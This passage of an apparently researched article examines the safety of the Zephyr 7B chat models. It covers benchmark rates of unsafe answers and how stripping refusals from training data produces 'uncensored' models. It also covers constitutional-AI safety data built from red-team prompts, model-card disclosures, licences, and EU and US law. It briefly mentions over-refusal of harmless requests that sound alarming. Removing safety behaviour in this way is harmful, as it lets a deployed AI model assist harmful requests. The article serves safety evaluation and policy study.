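| Misinformation | 73.7 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| Overall | 68.7 | 75.5 | 86.9 |

Zephyr's overall score of 75.5 corresponds to an average rating of about 4.0 out of 5, against 4.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. It isn't the percentage of answers that were safe, so it can't be compared directly with the unsafe response rates in SimpleSafetyTests. The rankings can be compared, and in both tests Zephyr-beta did better than Mistral 7B Instruct and clearly worse than a Llama 2-Chat model.

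Zephyr's results also varied by category. It was about 30 points behind on crime and unethical behaviour, where the safe answer is often a refusal, but it had the best score of all six models on misinformation, professional advice, and environmental and social ethics. Its preference data, which GPT-4 had rated for honesty, may have helped with questions that call for accuracy, such as those about conspiracy theories. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in training data explain such patterns, but they did not test this.

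The weak point of this test is its use of GPT-3.5 as the judge. Vidgen and colleagues had checked five automatic judges against their human labels and found accuracies from 45% to 89%, with GPT-4 the most accurate. They had also considered Zephyr-beta as a judge, but it couldn't follow the instructions. GPT-3.5 was not among the five, so its reliability is hard to gauge. Using many questions reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

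OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, has a page for Zephyr, but no provider has offered the model there since 27 May 2025.

### Why Zephyr refused anything

Beta avoided an unsafe answer to 64 of the 100 prompts despite having no safety training, most likely because it learned some caution from its teacher models. The H4 team filtered many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's stock disclaimers out of UltraChat by searching for set phrases, but this would have missed refusals worded differently. GPT-4 may also have given cautious answers high ratings in the preference data.

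The other models in SimpleSafetyTests offer some support for this. Dolly and Open Assistant learned from human-written examples and had the two highest unsafe response rates, 69% and 60%. Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT and had a rate of 24%. The comparison is rough because Dolly and Open Assistant are both built on Pythia, an older base model than Vicuna's.

Vicuna and Wizard-Mega make a better comparison because both are 13-billion-parameter Llama models trained partly on the same kind of shared ChatGPT conversations. Wizard-Mega's developer had removed answers that contained "As an AI language model" or refused the request. Lambert describes this filtering as the usual way to make an "uncensored" model, a name he finds confusing because nobody had explicitly censored the models. Wizard-Mega's unsafe response rate was 50%, about twice Vicuna's. Its developer also used other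 datasets, so the filtering may not account for the whole difference. Still, this comparison is the closest thing to evidence that removing refusals from training data has the effect the H4 team warned of.

Wizard-Mega's model card even has the same safety warning as alpha's, almost word for word. By October 2023 this was evidently a stock sentence.

The forum user's theory, that refusals come from the web text used to train the base model, could also be partly right. Separating these explanations would require training Mistral 7B on several versions of the same data, with and without the cautious answers, and running the same safety test on each. Until then, the inherited caution explanation is plausible but untested.

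### Why beta was less safe than alpha

The oddest result in SimpleSafetyTests is alpha's 9% rate of unsafe answers, a quarter of beta's, because the same team built both models from the same base model and source datasets. A forum user, haha-point, asked in a thread, *What's the difference between zephyr-7b-beta and zephyr-7b-alpha?* The only reply mentioned beta's extra epochs of training.

The training logs point to more differences than that. Since $\beta$ is the ratio of the change in reward to the change in log-probability, two rows of a log are enough to work it out. Between steps 100 and 200 of the run in Hugging Face's card for alpha, the average reward of the chosen answers fell by 0.195 and their log-probability by 3.90 nats:

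$$\beta = \frac{0.195}{3.90} = 0.05$$

That is half of beta's value, so training penalized alpha half as much for moving away from its SFT model. Subtracting the change from the final log-probability also gives the log-probability before DPO began.

| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| DPO epochs | 1 | 3 |
| $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability of chosen answers before DPO | −287 | −254 |
| Fall for chosen answers (nats) | 10 | 45 |
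| Fall for rejected answers (nats) | 38 | 83 |
| Unsafe response rate | 9% | 36% |

Extra DPO is one possible cause. Despite the higher $\beta$, Zephyr-7B-beta ended up much further from its SFT model than Zephyr-7B-alpha did. If the SFT model had inherited some caution from ChatGPT, long training on pairs chosen mainly for helpfulness could have removed it. The few sample answers from Tunstall and colleagues do little to support this explanation, since they were if anything milder after DPO.

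Different filtering is the other possible explanation. The card for alpha refers to "a variant" of UltraChat, while Hugging Face's card for beta refers to a filtered and preprocessed version, so the team may have removed more of the cautious answers the second time. The starting log-probabilities are consistent with this, since they show that the two runs began with different SFT models or used different evaluation pairs. They don't show which of these differed, or whether the difference was related to refusals.

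Both explanations are untested, and both could be true. The most direct check would be to run SimpleSafetyTests on beta's SFT model and then on copies saved after each epoch of DPO. A high rate of unsafe responses from the SFT model would point to the filtering, while a steady rise during DPO would point to the extra training.

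## Warnings, licences and open-model releases, 2024 to 2026

The H4 team kept releasing Zephyr models with the same safety warning through the spring of 2024. By then it had also published a way to add the missing safety training.

### H4's safety data for open models

The team described its method, an idea borrowed from Anthropic, in Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* on 1 February 2024. A chat model answers a harmful question, such as how to steal an iPhone from an Apple shop. In response to a second prompt, it criticises that answer in the light of a written principle, and in response to a third, it rewrites the answer without the harmful content. The rewritten answers serve as SFT examples and, paired with the originals, as preference data in which the rewritten answer is marked as better.

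The team took about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for preference pairs. Mistral 7B Instruct generated both answers in each pair, which avoided the difficulty of getting harmful answers from a commercial teacher model. The team wanted a helpful model, "preferably with no alignment baked in", and noted that Mistral 7B Instruct didn't seem to have many guardrails.

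The team then trained the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat plus the new safety data and tested it on ten red-team prompts. The model avoided harmful content on all ten, while a comparison model without the safety data did so on five. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but ten prompts are too few to give a useful rate, and the team called this part of the work a "vibes based evaluation".

Helpfulness didn't clearly suffer. Adding a small share of the safety data raised the MT-Bench score after SFT from about 6.25 to 6.38, perhaps because the answers rewritten by Mistral 7B Instruct passed on some of that model's general skill. After DPO the scores varied more, with no significant drop. These results are in slight tension with Zephyr-beta's model card, which attributed part of its MT-Bench score to the removal of "in-built alignment". Both findings can be right, since stock disclaimers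 may lower scores while well-written refusals don't. MT-Bench doesn't measure whether the new model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The team released a model trained on this data, under Apache 2.0. Featherless' *HuggingFaceH4/mistral-7b-anthropic* (2024), a hosting company's listing, dates it to 29 January.

### The later Zephyr models

None of this changed the Zephyr series. On 1 March the team trained its third Zephyr from Google's Gemma 7B, using dialogues from ChatGPT and 7,000 prompts with answers ranked by GPT-4. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma* repeats the beta warning word for word apart from the model's name. It lists dozens of benchmark scores, none for harmful requests. Google's card for Gemma, *Model Page*, reports results on several public safety benchmarks and states that the models met the company's internal limits on matters such as child safety.

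In April the developers released a far larger model under Apache 2.0, again with the beta warning. It has 141 billion parameters, and they built it on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B with the data company Argilla and the Korean university KAIST. They wanted to test a newer preference method, odds ratio preference optimization, which needs no separate SFT stage. Training used 7,000 examples and took 1.3 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. The model card at first understated how many parameters the model uses at a time, and lewtun corrected the figure throughout in *Fix active number of params in model card*. In the warning, that edit changed only the model's name.

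The team did not explain in either card why it left out its own safety data. Both models were partly demonstrations of training methods, and adding a warning took less work than another round of training and testing. By then, though, a basic safety test with SimpleSafetyTests also took little work.

### Five hundred model cards

By 2026 almost every popular open model came with a model card of some kind. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January.

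| What the release included | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| A permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |

The second figure is probably too favourable to the developers, because Chae and colleagues searched for safety information by keyword and some of their keywords are very broad. "Capabilities" counts towards both weapons and information security, and "synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content. The card for Zephyr 7B Gemma would match that last category simply because it describes the model's training data as synthetic.

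How much a model card contained depended mainly on who wrote it. Meta and Google used many safety terms, while the cards for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, used few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, so user demand doesn't seem to lead developers to write better documentation.

One of the study's criticisms is that safety sections often consist of a disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what was tested or how the model failed. Zephyr's warning fits this description. It did not indicate how often the model would comply with harmful requests, and Vidgen and colleagues later found that it complied with about one in three. The study's proposed template covers observed behaviour on direct requests, role-play and gradual escalation, along with the size of the test and who judged the answers.

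The other criticism is that developers often hide the influence of teacher models. Someone who adopts such a model can't tell whether its refusals come from its developer or from a system like ChatGPT, so they can't predict what further training might disturb. The H4 team was more open about Zephyr than the developers Chae and colleagues describe. It named its teachers and datasets and warned that it had removed some of the alignment in the data, but it did not list its filters.

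### Why a card cannot restrict an MIT licence

Zephyr-beta's early restriction to education and research contradicted the MIT licence its developers had already granted, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice.

Apache 2.0 has the same effect through more detailed terms. As Chae and colleagues explain, it grants broad rights without conditions on use, lists everything a person must do to redistribute the work, and doesn't require anyone to accept further terms. These licences come from a tradition that rules out use restrictions on principle, since the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of activity.

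Contract law offers the developer little help. A use policy normally binds people only if they agreed to it or had proper notice of it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that users can see only by following a link. Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen is weak on both agreement and notice, because most of the models are released under Apache 2.0 and their model cards don't mention the policy.

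A developer who wants enforceable limits must write them into the licence, as Meta does for Llama. Zephyr 7B Gemma inherited limits because it falls under Google's terms for Gemma, which list prohibited uses. It is uncertain whether even these limits are enforceable, because the licences rest largely on copyright and no court has settled whether copyright covers a model's weights. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that also covers other legal rights and attaches a use policy. That would remove the contradiction, but the developer would still have no practical way to see what people do with a downloaded model.

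### Is a warning enough?

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave open releases their most prominent official support. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments and found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Groups that favour openness welcomed the report, including Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute, in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

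NTIA based its reasoning on marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what closed models, search engines and earlier open models already pose. Zephyr-7B-beta added little by this measure, because Mistral 7B Instruct was already public and gave more unsafe answers in the same test. The agency did not assess models this small because its mandate covered only those with at least 10 billion parameters, a threshold the 141-billion-parameter Zephyr far exceeded. It conceded that size is a poor guide to capability, since newer small models can match older large ones. Zephyr-7B-beta's MT-Bench score against Llama 2-Chat 70B is a fair example.

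Low marginal risk is a good reason for a government not to ban a model, but a much weaker reason for a developer to skip an easy precaution. NTIA expressly denied that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

Supporters have a stronger argument when it comes to research. Open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals study safety without a large company's permission, and H4's own recipe needed a model with few guardrails as its starting point. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, followed that recipe with a later version of Mistral 7B Instruct as its "helpful-only" model. But a team can give researchers a helpful-only model without making it the version that everyone downloads, by publishing a safer one next to it.

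Mistral's Arthur Mensch had argued that whoever deploys a model should add the safeguards, and the tools for this have improved. OpenAI, for example, offers an open-weight classifier that judges text against a policy the deployer writes. The smaller of its two versions has 20 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Zephyr-7B-beta. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the classifier can take a lot of time and computing power. A company building a tutor for children, an example the H4 team used when arguing for guardrails, can meet those demands, but someone who chose a 7B model because it runs on a laptop probably won't.

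Defenders of helpful-only releases can also point out that removing safety training from open weights takes far less effort than training a new model, so the protection it offers against a determined person is limited. Safety training still matters for everyone else, who will mostly use a model as released and may not know if it lacks that training.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform the public. They reply that model cards are for technically capable developers. This is reasonable for a developer choosing between models, but people who use the finished product through a chat window don't see the warning in the model card. On this point, critics of warning-only releases have the better argument, at least for models that end up in consumer products.

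The critics are also right that a developer can't recall downloaded copies, as NTIA noted. Corrections to a warning don't reach every copy either. The hosting company FriendliAI shows the improved safety wording on its Zephyr-beta page, but a compressed copy, Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2*, still has the old sentence about "techniques like RLHF". Chae and colleagues suggest digitally signed cards and metadata that would travel with each copy. That would help when people copy a model in good faith, and Zephyr's case suggests that most discrepancies in the warnings arise innocently.

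Zephyr's warning met the modest disclosure standard that Paul Röttger had asked of Mistral. A better standard would have been to publish a test result with the warning, which would have taken little work and left researchers free to use the model.

### What the law requires of a 7B model

The thresholds in current law count the arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

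$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Mistral has not published $D$ for its 7.3-billion-parameter model, but the formula gives the amount of text at which such a model would cross each line.

| Threshold | Operations | Tokens needed at 7.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | $10^{23}$ | 2.3 trillion |
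| EU: presumed systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | 230 trillion |
| California: frontier model | $10^{26}$ | 2,300 trillion |

Zephyr-7B-beta is far below the upper two thresholds. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the law's threshold to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues conclude that most open-weight models fall outside the law.

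The European Commission's guidelines list example models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, and according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, their training took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A new 7B model would therefore probably exceed the EU's lowest threshold and count as a general-purpose model, and its developer would have duties under the AI Act.

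The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists those duties. Developers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Open-source releases below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but still need the copyright policy and the data summary, neither of which concerns harmful answers. The exemption therefore removes the only listed duty that would require a developer to describe a small open model's limitations to companies that build on it.

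The EU AI Act's open-source exemption also depends on the licence. The law firm BCLP notes in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. Zephyr-alpha's original licence would not have met this condition, but the MIT licence that replaced it would. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, which can often go in a model card.

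As a fine-tuner, the H4 team would probably have had no duties at all. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The team's runs lasted up to four hours on 16 A100 chips. Even at each chip's top speed of about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a run comes to

$$16 \times 4 \times 3600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \approx 7 \times 10^{19}$$

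If training Mistral 7B took $10^{23}$ operations, a third of that is more than 400 times the compute used to fine-tune Zephyr. The guidelines don't bind courts, but Zephyr is far below their threshold.

These EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers of models released before the duties began, such as Mistral 7B, have until August 2027 to comply.

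### Open models on harmful prompts in 2026

Because the law requires so little, safety training depends on the developer, and the results vary widely. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) tested three open-weight and three closed models on 600 public test prompts, with no system prompt or content filter. Most of the prompts came from a set Röttger had helped write, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. GPT-5 graded both prompts and answers, and classified a little under half of the prompts as harmful. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to those prompts.

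| Model | Weights | Harmful answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 27.0% |

The least safe model's rate is almost four times that of the safest, which has open weights. The exact rates deserve some caution because the grader counted some accurate historical answers as violent, and it came from the same company as three of the models, including the two with the lowest rates.

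The gap is much wider among models close to Zephyr's size. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave 300 plainly worded harmful requests to each of five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Mistral 7B gave usable help with 91% of them. The five models together did so for 343 of 1,500 requests (22.9%), so the other four accounted for 70 of 1,200, or about 6%. Two of those four were from Google's Gemma family and two from Meta's Llama family.

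An AI judge assigned most of the labels, and a human reviewer agreed with 93 out of 100 in a random sample. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the safer models refuse too much. Its figure for Mistral can't be compared with the 49% in SimpleSafetyTests, since the prompts and the rules for judging were different. Still, the difference between 91% and 6% is too large for these details to explain. The smallest of the four safer models has 3 billion parameters, less than half as many as Zephyr-7B-beta, so small size doesn't prevent safety training.
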